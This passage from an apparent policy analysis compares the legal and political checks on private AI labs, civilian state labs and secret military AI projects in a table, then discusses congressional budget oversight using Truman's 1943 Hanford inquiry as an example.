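The table compares private labs under binding public rules with two kinds of state project. The entries are judgements based on the laws and cases above.

| Check | Private labs under public rules | Civilian state lab | Secret military project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can refuse the government | Yes, at some cost | No | No |
| Separate safety authority | Yes, if Congress creates one | Yes, if the president can't replace it | Probably advisory |
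| US state laws | Apply, unless federal law overrides them | Only if Congress allows it | Only if Congress allows it |
| Lawsuits over harm | Possible | Limited | Very limited |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Can test released models | Depends on what the lab releases | Rely mostly on leaks |
| Congress | Laws and hearings | Laws, hearings and the budget | The budget and closed hearings |

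Congress is the one check that state ownership could strengthen. A state lab would depend on Congress for money, which Congress could withhold or attach conditions to, whereas a private lab can operate without public money. But Congress can use that power only if its members know what they are paying for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war spending, began asking about the huge plant at Hanford. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.
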